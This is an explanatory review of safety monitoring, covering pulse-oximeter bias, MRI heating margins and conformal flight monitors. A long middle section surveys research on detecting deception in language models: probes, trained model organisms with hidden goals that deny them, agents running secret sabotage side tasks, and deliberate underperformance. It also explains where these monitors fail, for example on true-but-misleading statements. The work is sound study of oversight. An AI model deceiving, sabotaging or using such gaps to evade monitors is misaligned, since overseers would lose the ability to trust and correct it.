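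*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. Oximeter readings of 92% to 96% would normally reassure a doctor. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the true saturation behind such readings was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In a second group of patients from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

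Skin pigment also absorbs light, and a conventional oximeter does not measure it separately. The relation between the light ratio and oxygen saturation can therefore change with skin pigment. Averaging over a few mostly light-skinned volunteers during calibration would hide the problem. Hospitals had used oximeters routinely since the 1980s, and doctors had also been taking arterial samples from very ill patients, so the evidence accumulated in hospital records until someone compared the two measurements by race. Local SAR has no equivalent of the arterial sample.

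The US Food and Drug Administration warned about the limits of pulse oximeters in February 2021. Its 2013 guidance had asked manufacturers to test at least ten volunteers, including at least two with dark skin or 15% of the group, whichever was larger. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance that would raise the minimum to 150 volunteers and require manufacturers to include people from across a ten-point scale of skin tones, to check whether accuracy differs between groups.

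## Deception by language models as a hidden hazard

Researchers have to define a lie before they can simulate one. They use several definitions of deception, most of which depend on what the model believes.

### What a detector has to infer

Under a common definition, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. To distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, a detector therefore has to infer what the model believes as well as check whether the statement is true.

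Some researchers also want to detect intent. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) want to detect strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. They compare it with deception in animals. A stick insect fools predators with its shape and cannot do otherwise. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, regardless of what its owner believes. A poker player's bluff is strategic deception because the player bluffs based on what the opponent will conclude, and would play differently against an opponent with different beliefs.

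Researchers can't look up a model's beliefs, so they infer them from behaviour. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict what it does. This works fairly well for animals, whose motives are easy to guess. If a hungry dog walks past an open cupboard, it probably doesn't know about the food inside. A language model's motives are as uncertain as its beliefs. A chatbot also does little except produce text, so it seldom takes an action that could contradict its words.

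Researchers use probes to try to find the belief inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that examples labelled as lies score high and examples labelled as honest score low. The probe learns whatever separates the two groups, which may not be a belief.

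### Four substitutes for a known lie

The easiest way to get a labelled lie is to instruct a model to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts in which the user asks whether a statement is true and the model has instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. The last condition is meant to exclude wrong answers that come from ignorance.

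Other labels come from facts in the transcript. If a software tool reports that a test failed and the model then tells the user it passed, the transcript shows that the statement is false. Labeling the statement deceptive requires assuming only that the model took in the tool's report.

When the transcript contains no such fact, researchers can ask the model a question without pressure and treat the answer as its belief. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) kept a multiple-choice question only if the model chose the same answer in all ten neutral attempts. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and collected replies that followed the hint without mentioning it.

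The most elaborate method is to train a model to hide something. A model organism is a language model that researchers have given a known hidden trait so that they can test detectors on it. Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute made 13 of them for *Did you lie?* (2026). One acts on the belief that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender if asked.

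To make an organism, Cooney and colleagues wrote a prompt describing the hidden behaviour and collected the original model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another model edited the answers slightly to make them more consistent. The team then removed the prompt and trained the original model on the answers so that it would behave as if the prompt were still there.

Training a model to lie may produce a habit without a belief behind it. Cooney and colleagues therefore discarded any lie from their model organisms (models trained to lie) unless the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, clearly showed the belief. They also tested some organisms on new kinds of task. The gender organisms behaved as intended in 60% of these cases for one base model and 78% for its successor. An earlier organism from another team, trained to treat the user as female,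 still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. An organism trained to do badly at English-language maths questions reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new ones. Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

### Reflex, role-play or changed belief

Smith and colleagues argue that labels like these can be wrong about what the model was doing, even when it said exactly what the researchers intended.

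A language model that misleads people may be acting on reflex. One model in the literature gives wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It is probably carrying out a trained response and may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. A less obvious case is a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities and penalised any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This might be a plan to conceal the bias, or just a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. To tell the difference, researchers would have to change what the model has reason to believe about its reader and see whether its behaviour changes too.

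The model may also have been playing a role. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents. There has been a breach, and the president asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, and assured the president that all was well. MASK counts this reply as dishonest because it contradicts the facts of the scenario, but an actor who says false lines is not deceiving the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer.

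Finally, the prompt may have changed what the model believed. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, this difficulty disappeared. In the first case, "I am Qwen" may have been sincere. If so, a label based on what Gemini says about itself elsewhere would wrongly count the statement as a lie.

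Labeling deception from the chain of thought helps because a model that writes down its plan to deceive leaves little doubt. But if the model doesn't write down its plan, its deception is labeled honest, so these labels cannot show whether a detector would catch it. Model organisms don't remove the difficulty, since researchers still have to check that the training produced a belief. Cooney and colleagues call this circular. Establishing that a model holds a belief it denies is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they already have some way to detect.

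Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple lies will fail on strategic ones, though they do not claim that the detectors will fail. They add that developers would want such evidence before taking a costly step such as pausing a deployment.

### Detecting knowing falsehoods instead of intent

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, respond by narrowing the target. They leave intent aside and try to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. They accept that a model believes something if any one of these holds:

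- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool's output.
- The model says it reliably once researchers remove the pressure to say the opposite.
- The model did well in training that it could not have done well in without absorbing the belief.

A falsehood is contextual if the conversation contains the evidence that it is false, and introspective if labeling it false requires knowledge of the particular model. A model's false denial that it has a secret goal is introspective, because the same words could be true coming from another model.

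Dropping intent removes much of the first objection, but the other two remain. Smith and colleagues had already considered dropping it and noted that it is still unclear whether a character's lines in a story count as false, or whether a belief persists when the prompt changes.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settle the question of role-play by decree. In their work, a model lies when it contradicts what its default assistant character consistently says without any incentive to lie. A model playing a flat-earther therefore lies when it says the Earth is flat. Their reason is practical, since the user receives the same false information either way. Cooney and colleagues take a different view, that some role-playing prompts may lead the model to adopt the false belief sincerely, in which case it isn't lying.

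The definitions give different labels to the same behaviour. The table applies them as their authors word them:

| What the model does | Strategic deception | Knowing falsehood | Contradicts the default assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts something it believes false, to mislead the user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleads the user with a carefully chosen true statement | Yes | No | No |
| Plays a flat-earther on request and says the Earth is flat | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
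| Answers wrongly after a trained cue, and correctly otherwise | Probably not | Probably | Yes |

The most serious gap in lie detectors is that they can miss statements that are true but misleading. An agent could report that all the tests it ran had passed, without mentioning that it skipped the one likely to fail. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) challenges lie detectors on this ground, because they assume that deceiving and lying are the same. Follow-up questions can reduce the gap. If the user asks the agent whether it left anything out and it answers "No", it has stated a falsehood that a probe could detect. This works only if someone asks a question that covers the omission.

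### The FIBS dataset and its probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues' dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood. All the labels rest on facts in the transcript or on well-known facts, so the team could use the same transcripts to train probes for many models.

About 76% of the transcripts come from existing datasets with a question added at the end. For example, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant says "Yes" or "No". "No" is false if the original answer was honest, and "Yes" is false if it was deceptive, so both words appear in true and false statements and the probe cannot succeed by recognising the word. In another 18%, models play games that involve deception, respond to instructions or pressure to lie, or continue a conversation in which the assistant has already behaved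 badly. The remaining 6% cover special cases, such as an assistant that misreports what a tool did.

The team balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length. Using judgments from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model given a similar definition, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. This estimate measures how consistently the team applied its definition, not whether the definition is right.

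The probes take activations from six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the way through the model, and leave the model unchanged. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four designs. The simplest averages the scores of six linear probes that each use the last word of the transcript. The largest, the axial probe, combines information across layers and across all the words of the final exchange. The other two are a small neural network for each layer and EFC, which uses the average of the activations and how they vary together. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, the simplest design has about 25,000 parameters and the largest has about 7.3 million.

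To test a statement, the team often adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and supplies the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn. The final score is the probe's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". If an unusual topic raises every score, so that "Yes" gets 0.9 and "No" gets 0.8, the difference is only 0.1 and the topic's effect mostly cancels out. If the statement was a lie, "Yes" is false and "No" is true, so the difference should be large.

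### Sabotage against monitors that read text

The team tested the probes on AI agents that work with software tools. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces, each agent ran each of 14 scenarios 50 times. In half the runs, the agent's instructions also included a secret side task that the user had not asked for. BashArena, a set of programming and system-administration jobs, has 628 usable tasks and four possible side tasks.

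After every step, the probe scored the agent's two possible answers to a question about unrequested actions. A language model judge marked the first step that served the side task. That step and all later ones counted as sabotage. Earlier steps, and every step of an honest run, counted as innocent.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probes with language models that read the transcript but not the agent's reasoning. They reported the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sabotage step scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

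| Test | Best probe | Best text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

These differences are small, but they are larger when false alarms have to be rare. At a threshold that flags 1% of innocent steps, the EFC probe on the large Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large model. The probes are also much cheaper to run. But when Kimi K3 was the agent in SHADE-Arena, a monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol caught the most sabotage steps at the 1% threshold, with refused requests counted as alarms.

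The comparison favours the probes because the text monitors could not see the agent's instructions, which contained the side task, while the agent's activations depend on everything in its context. A probe might therefore respond to the written instruction, which would be missing if a real model developed a harmful aim of its own. The design partly guards against this, because about a third of the innocent steps for the large Qwen model came from runs with a side task, before the agent had started on it. A probe that responded only to the instruction would have wrongly flagged those steps.

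Developers who can read the agent's reasoning could also use a monitor that checks that reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues left such monitors out of their test because they expect future models' reasoning to become harder to monitor.

### The same denial, true or false

A text monitor cannot distinguish a lying model from an honest one when both give the same denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with eight model organisms. They took seven from Cooney and colleagues and trained the eighth to steer business customers who ask about graphics processors towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. This model behaves like the original with customers on a free plan.

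The team asked two model organisms whether they had a particular hidden goal. Both said no, but one did have the goal and was lying. The team removed the chain of thought, so the transcripts had the same structure. The axial probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials.

Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on their organisms a few months earlier. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The median for a standard linear probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the organisms. A probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team had used the chain of thought to select the lies.

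The two results are closer than they look, because balanced accuracy depends on where the team sets the alarm threshold, and a badly placed threshold can hide a useful signal. By AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, both of Cooney and colleagues' probes still scored 0.75 on the organisms. Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe had a median of 0.91 across all eight, a clear improvement, although the two teams used different sets of answers.

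The 94% is not typical either. When the team set each organism's threshold to flag 2% of its own honest answers, the axial probe caught a median of only about 40% of the lies. A developer checking an unfamiliar model would not have answers known to be honest for setting the threshold. A much simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to admit or deny the lie when asked, did about as well. It reached a median AUROC of 0.91 and caught 39% of the lies. Some of the improvement over Cooney and colleagues may therefore come from the follow-up question or the choice of test cases rather than FIBS.

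The choice of test cases probably made the task easier. The test included only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not. The probe never received the chain of thought, but the model had written something incriminating there just before every lie. The result may not hold for a model that lies without writing any sign of it.

The probes also scored high on two further tests of introspective falsehoods. In the test with hints, the model was then asked whether it would have given the same answer without help. "Yes" is false whether the hint persuaded the model or put pressure on it, so the objection about changed beliefs does not affect the label. The axial probe had a nearly perfect AUROC on most of the larger models. The other test used politically sensitive questions that Chinese models are known to answer falsely. All four probe designs reached at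 least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, but this test left out every answer that the judge did not rate as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that FIBS is largely artificial and that only 5.5% of its transcripts contain any reasoning. Other models or people wrote the training transcripts for almost all the models they tested, so the probes learned from lies that the tested models had read but not told. They also warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use, and that a probe may miss a harmful character that is not active during the test.

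### From one kind of lie to another

Probes can separate lies from honest answers almost perfectly when the test resembles the training. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Google's Gemma 3 models and tested each on three kinds of deception. For the largest model, the AUROC was:

| Trained on | Tested on instructed false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
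|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.15 is worse than guessing, because the probe usually ranked the honest answer as more deceptive. This is a distribution shift in the relation between input and hazard, since the same pattern of activations goes with lying in one dataset and honesty in another. On a smaller Gemma model, the probe trained on role-play scored 0.85 on MASK, so larger models did not make transfer easier here.

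Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, looked for a single probe that worked across ten deception datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best all-round alternative raised this by 0.032, and choosing the best probe for each kind of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper estimate, because they chose each probe after seeing the test results. They conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use a probe for each.

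Natarajan and colleagues' experiments also suggest why transfer is poor. Each training pair used the same factual statement, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. They cut off the end of the statement so the probe could not detect whether it was true. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. They take this as a sign that the probes detect an intention to deceive.

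In 29% to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples of instructed lying, the model ignored the instruction and answered correctly, yet the probes gave these examples almost the same scores as the successful lies. As Kumar notes, the probes could be detecting an intention to deceive, or only which instruction the model received. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) supports the second explanation with a control experiment in which probes could still identify the instruction even though the model's replies stated nothing that could be true or false.

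Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar problem with eight existing probes. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, some answering as an ordinary assistant and some as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as an astrologer or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed to separate true answers from false ones, especially when both appeared under the same character's instructions. Several tracked something that usually accompanies truth, such as whether the answer complied with instructions or how likely the model was to give it. All eight failed at least one test that separated truth from these other factors. A ninth probe, which the team trained on more carefully chosen examples, passed every test, but the team had designed the tests itself.

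More varied training can repair some failures. When Kumar changed only the writing style of the responses, probes on the largest model did no better than guessing. He then added four styles to the training data and tested on four others, and the average AUROC returned to 0.98. The FIBS probes also worked on sabotage tasks unlike anything in their training set, though the amount of data seems to have mattered more than its variety. With 15,000 or more transcripts, training on more families changed the average AUROC on SHADE-Arena by no more than 0.015.

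### One lie in 10,000 messages

A test set usually contains similar numbers of lies and honest answers. If the numbers are equal, and a probe catches 94% of lies and flags 3% of honest answers, 97% of its alarms will be correct. Lies may be far rarer in ordinary use, which would lower that percentage.

Suppose one message in 10,000 is a lie. In 10,000 messages, the probe would raise on average 0.94 true alarms and 0.03 × 9,999, or about 300, false ones. Only 0.94 / 300.9, or about 0.3%, of the alarms would be true. In general, if a share π of messages are lies, and the probe catches a share r of them and flags a share f of honest messages, then

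share of alarms that are true = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

| Lies per 10,000 messages | 94% caught, 3% false alarms | 40% caught, 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 24% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 69% |

The second column of percentages uses the median result for the eight organisms. The frequency of lies in every row is an assumption, because nobody knows how often any deployed model lies.

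The alarms are still informative. Someone who read the 301 flagged messages would have a 94% chance of reading the lie, compared with 3% for 301 messages picked at random. This would be useful for what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope, in which a lie detector is one of several tools for auditing a model. The strong hope, which they consider well out of reach, is to be able to say with at least 95% confidence that, for example, a model doesn't have a certain goal.

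Reading the flagged messages helps only if the reader can recognise the lie. When a true denial and a false one are worded identically, the reader can't tell them apart from the text and would need other evidence about the model.

If one message in 10,000 is a lie, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be true. To show such a low rate with 95% confidence, a team would need roughly 32,000 independent honest messages with no false alarms, according to the 3/n rule used for rare side effects. One of the organisms supplied 505 honest denials. Even if the probe had flagged none of them, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 0.6%.

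False alarms also add up over a long task. Honest SHADE-Arena runs by the large Qwen model averaged about 31 steps. If each innocent step had an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, about 27% of honest runs of that length would contain at least one false alarm. The real share is probably lower, because false alarms tend to occur together within a run.

### A label from physics or from a definition

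Two teams can label the same transcript differently without either making a mistake if they define lying differently. In MRI, the label is a physical quantity, local SAR, so teams that simulate the same body, coil and drive setting should get nearly the same value. If they don't, at least one of them has made a mistake.

A model organism is the closest equivalent of a phantom, since its makers know what they tried to build into it. A team can measure a phantom's conductivity separately and heat it with a temperature probe inside, but nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring a model's beliefs. Researchers can question the model, read its reasoning or observe its behaviour, and each of these methods can mislead in the ways Smith and colleagues describe.

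The label and the probe disagreed for the maths organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the organism's denials. The team concluded that the probe was probably working and that the organism did not necessarily believe, at that moment, that it had the goal. They had some evidence for this, since the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. They also consulted an activation oracle, a language model trained to interpret another model's activations, but the oracle is also a learned monitor that needs validation. If a heating network disagreed with the simulation, its developers could not use the network's prediction as evidence that the simulated SAR was wrong.

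Whether a monitor passes or fails can depend on how deception is defined. When the Bird Labs organism talks to customers on the free plan, it also denies having the goal, and the probe flags only 2% of these denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues designed the organism so that these denials would be true, which makes the 2% a low false-alarm rate. Someone who thinks the model still has the goal, because it would act on it for the next business customer, would say that the probe missed 98% of the lies.

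## Adding a safety margin to a prediction

A monitor that sometimes underestimates the hazard can still be useful if the operator raises every prediction before comparing it with the limit. But Laakso and colleagues report that uncertainty about hot spots in parallel transmission often leads to large margins that reduce imaging performance.

### One factor for every prediction

The simplest margin is a safety factor, a fixed number that multiplies every prediction. To find it, a team simulates many cases, divides the true peak by the predicted peak in each, and takes the largest ratio. Meliadò and colleagues obtained a factor of 1.62 for their prostate network this way. Excluding outliers by a standard statistical cut-off lowers the factor to 1.36, which still covers more than 99.9% of the 5,750 cases, so at most five cases account for the difference. With a limit of 10 W/kg, the scanner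 has to stop at a prediction of 6.2 W/kg under the larger factor and 7.4 W/kg under the smaller one.

A fixed factor also adds most where the prediction is already high. At an input of 1 watt per channel, a factor of 1.62 raises a prediction of 3 W/kg to 4.9 W/kg, yet only 0.1% of true peaks across all 23 bodies and all phase settings exceed 3.8 W/kg. A true peak 1.62 times the prediction is plausible when the prediction is low, but hardly plausible when it is near the top of the range. Meliadò and colleagues compared five prediction methods, and for almost all of them, multiplying even an average prediction by the method's factor put it above the 99.9% bound.

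The factor of 1.36 adds too little margin when the prediction is low. It adds only 0.36 W/kg to a prediction of 1 W/kg, and Meliadò and colleagues note that the chance of underestimation is higher than 0.1% for low predictions.

Published safety factors depend on the coil, the part of the body and the people studied. *Specific absorption rate intersubject variability in 7T* (2013) found a factor of 1.4 sufficient for predicting heating in the head from one generic head model. For the prostate array, *Intersubject specific absorption rate variability analysis* (2019) put the factor for differences between people at 1.6 to 1.8 when the prediction comes from a single body model. *A high-resolution pediatric female whole-body numerical model* cites a general factor of 1.5, along with simulations of a newborn's head at 7 tesla. That factor would just cover the newborn's peak local SAR in one coil,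 where it was 43.5% higher than an adult's, but not in another, where it was 2.43-fold higher.

The factor must also allow for errors outside the monitor. Steensma and colleagues counted three sources of error for the prostate array: 77% for the coil simulation, 39% for differences between people and phase settings, and 12% for power measurement. Multiplying them gives 1.77 × 1.39 × 1.12, or about 2.8, while their square-root rule gives 1.9. Using 2.8 instead would lower the power limit from 4.5 watts per channel to about 3.1.

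A better monitor would reduce the safety factor only slightly. Steensma and colleagues suggest that a team with a model of the patient's own body could set the 39% to zero. By their rule, the factor would then fall only from 1.87 to 1.78, because the error of the coil simulation dominates the total.

### A margin that varies with the prediction

An operator who sees a prediction of 2.0 W/kg needs to know how high the true peak might be. Suppose a team had 10,000 simulated cases with a prediction of 2.0. It could find the value that only ten of the true peaks exceed. Using that value in place of 2.0 would leave a 0.1% chance of underestimation. The team could do the same for 2.1, 2.2 and so on.

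This is the conditional safety margin of Meliadò and colleagues. They had too few cases at each predicted value to count them directly, so they fitted smooth curves to the data. With E for the predicted peak and T for the true one, the procedure is:

1. Simulate many cases and record E and T for each.
2. Fit a joint density f(E, T), which describes how common each combination is. They used a sum of three to five bell-shaped distributions.
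3. Fit a density f(E) to the predictions alone. They used a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that starts at zero.
4. Divide the first by the second to get the density of the true peak for a given prediction:

f(T | E) = f(E, T) / f(E)

5. For each E, find the limit L at which the area under this curve above L equals the accepted chance of underestimation, ε:

∫ f(T | E) dT from L to ∞ = ε

6. Store L for predictions 0.01 W/kg apart, so that the scanner can look it up and interpolate.

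Meliadò and colleagues chose ε = 0.001. For a pulse that steps through several drive settings, they propose multiplying the whole SAR map at each step by L/E, adding up the maps over time, and only then finding the peak.

They compared the result with a less wasteful version of the fixed factor, which excludes outliers and caps every corrected prediction at the 99.9% bound. With the conditional margin, the average overestimation ranged from 41% for the network to 89% for one generic body with random phases. The table shows how much the margin reduced this overestimation across the types of drive setting they tested.

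| Method | Reduction in average overestimation compared with the capped factor |
|---|---|
| One generic body | Less than 10% |
| Highest peak among the other bodies | 4% to 12% |
| Most similar body | Up to 15% |
| Highest peak among the five most similar bodies | Up to 15% |
| Network | 16% to 28% |

The network gained most because its predictions follow the true peaks most closely. Meliadò and colleagues expect that a network trained without the lopsided penalty would need a larger fixed factor, so the conditional margin would have had a greater advantage.

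The margin for a 0.1% chance of underestimation depends more on the shape of the fitted bell curves than on observed failures. If 300 of the 5,750 cases have predictions close to some value, one would expect only 0.3 of them to lie beyond the limit for that value. The margin the team also calculated for a 0.001% chance, or one case in 100,000, relies on the curves even more.

The fit is weakest at the edges of the range, where step 4 divides one very small number by another. Meliadò and colleagues saw large overestimates for very low predictions, which they consider harmless because such predictions are rare.

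### What happens when the predictor is poor

A simplified example shows how the margin depends on the quality of the predictor. Suppose true peaks follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.0 W/kg and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.58 W/kg. The predictions also follow a bell curve, and their correlation with the true peaks is r. If a prediction lies z spreads above the average prediction, the limit for a 0.1% chance of underestimation is

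L = 2.0 + 0.58 × [rz + 3.09√(1 − r²)]

The term rz moves the limit up or down with the prediction. The square root is the fraction of the original standard deviation that remains once the prediction is known. In a normal distribution, 0.1% of values lie more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean.

| Correlation | Limit at a prediction two spreads low | Limit at an average prediction | Limit at a prediction two spreads high |
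|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.79 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| 0.5 | 2.97 | 3.55 | 4.13 |
| 0.9 | 1.74 | 2.78 | 3.83 |
| 0.99 | 1.10 | 2.25 | 3.40 |

With a correlation of 0, the predictor is useless and the limit is about 3.8 W/kg whatever it predicts. This is the population bound, the level that only 0.1% of all true peaks exceed. Meliadò and colleagues found that, for random phases, predictions from one generic body correlated so weakly with the true peaks that the conditional limit was almost constant at 3.8 W/kg.

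With a correlation of 0.9, the limit at an average prediction falls to about 2.8 W/kg, so the scanner could use 36% more power than the population bound allows. If the predictions have the same average and spread as the true peaks, the margin multiplies a prediction of 0.84 W/kg by 2.1, one of 2.0 W/kg by 1.4 and one of 3.16 W/kg by 1.2, whereas a fixed factor would multiply all three by the same number.

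When a prediction is two spreads high, the limit is slightly above the population bound. A high prediction is evidence that the patient is at the high end of the range, where more than one true peak in 1,000 exceeds 3.8 W/kg. Although few peaks in the population exceed the bound, capping the limit there adds risk for the patients with the highest predictions. In the example, the cap raises the chance of underestimation from 0.1% to 0.15% at two spreads high, and to about 19% at three.

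Predictions three spreads high occur only about once in 740 cases, so they barely affect an overall failure rate. Meliadò and colleagues report that capping the fixed factor kept the overall chance of underestimation below 0.2%, and that the chance is greater than 0.1% when the prediction is high.

### Testing the margin on the bodies that set it

Meliadò and colleagues fitted the margin to 250 drive settings per body and tested it on 1,000 others, all from the same 23 bodies.

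They held out each test body when training the network, but pooled the predictions for all 23 bodies to fit the margin. If one man's build made the network underestimate his heating, the 250 of his cases used to fit the margin would have widened it before it was tested on his other 1,000. The margin would not have been widened for a new patient with a different unusual build. The test shows that the fitted curves describe new drive settings well, but it hardly tests the assumption that 23 bodies represent all patients.

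A stricter test would be to fit the margin on 22 bodies, apply it to the remaining one, and repeat this for every body. This would need no new simulations.

Even if the assumption holds, 0.1% is an average over people and drive settings, so the 23 underestimates it allows in 23,000 cases could all come from the same person.

A team can make a much weaker claim without fitting curves. Suppose it records the highest ratio of true to predicted peak for each of 23 bodies that were not in the monitor's training data. If the next patient comes at random from the same population, that patient is as likely as any of the 23 to have the highest ratio of the 24, so the chance of exceeding all the earlier ratios is at most 1 in 24, or 4.2%.

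### Margins from ranked errors

Conformal prediction turns this argument into a general method. A team sets aside N cases that played no part in training and gives each a score, such as the ratio of true to predicted peak. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

as the factor for new predictions. The chance that a new case has a higher score is then at most ε. The method works with any predictor and makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. It does require the cases to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Random draws from one population meet this condition.

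For N = 23 and ε = 0.05, k is 22.8 rounded up to 23, so the factor is the largest ratio. For ε = 0.001, k would be 24, but there are only 23 scores. A team needs at least 999 held-out bodies to get a 0.1% margin this way. Counting each drive setting as a separate case would not lower this requirement, because settings from one body are not exchangeable with settings from a new patient.

Bodies held out to set the margin cannot be used for training. If Meliadò and colleagues had trained on 13 of their bodies and held out ten, the lowest miss rate they could have guaranteed would have been 1 in 11, or 9.1%.

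The guarantee is an average over all the sets of bodies a team might have drawn. A team that draws 23 easy bodies will get a factor that is too low and won't be able to tell. Because the 4.2% is an average, it is lower than the 12.2% from the zero-failure formula, which adds 95% confidence about the particular set tested.

A conformal margin can also vary from case to case. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) combined the method with a network that estimates a range for each pixel of an MRI image made from incomplete data. The resulting uncertainty maps agreed closely with the true errors. A scanner can measure the complete data needed to determine those errors, whereas the scores for local SAR would have to come from simulation.

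### A flight monitor calibrated on simulated crashes of the rules

Both the monitor and its margin can come from simulation, as in one flight-testing study. Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain, and they need a warning early enough to abort. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor meant to warn the pilot 0.25 seconds before sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g.

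The researchers simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. They varied each aircraft's properties randomly within a known range and ran simulations until 50 flights had become unsafe. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead from its last three states. The monitor then compares the predicted state's distance to the nearest unsafe example with its distance to the nearest safe one.

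Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold at the kth-ranked score among the 50 unsafe flights. For a miss rate of at most 10%, k is 51 × 0.9, rounded up to 46. With 50 flights, the team could not guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 51, or about 2%.

Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested it on 500 more simulated flights. The share of unsafe flights without a timely warning stayed below the chosen rate. A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration itself, gave fewer false alarms, but it works only when the safety rule is a known number.

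All of these tests used simulated aircraft. The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is one more random draw from the simulated range, just as a heating margin assumes that a patient is one more draw from a library of bodies. If the real aircraft lies outside that range, or the simulation's equations leave something out, the 10% no longer applies. The 10% also applies across different aircraft, not across repeated flights of one. In the team's model, an aircraft with given properties always responds the same way to the same manoeuvre, so the monitor would miss the danger on every repetition or on none.

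However, test pilots have an advantage over MRI operators. Instruments on the aircraft measure the sideways acceleration, so engineers can check after a real flight whether the warning came in time.

### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

Conformal guarantees fail under distribution shift because the old and new cases are no longer exchangeable. Suppose the ratio of true to predicted peak is normally distributed with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With many held-out cases, multiplying each prediction by about 1.16 gives a 5% miss rate. If the mean ratio in a new group of patients is 1.1, perhaps because their tissue conducts better than the simulation assumed, the same factor gives a miss rate of about 26%.

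The same condition applies to deception probes. A developer could rank a probe's scores on a model organism's lies and set the alarm threshold to miss at most 5% of similar lies. That guarantee would not extend to another model that lies for its own reasons. On an unfamiliar dataset, Kumar's probes often ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies, so a threshold set on one dataset could fail badly on another.

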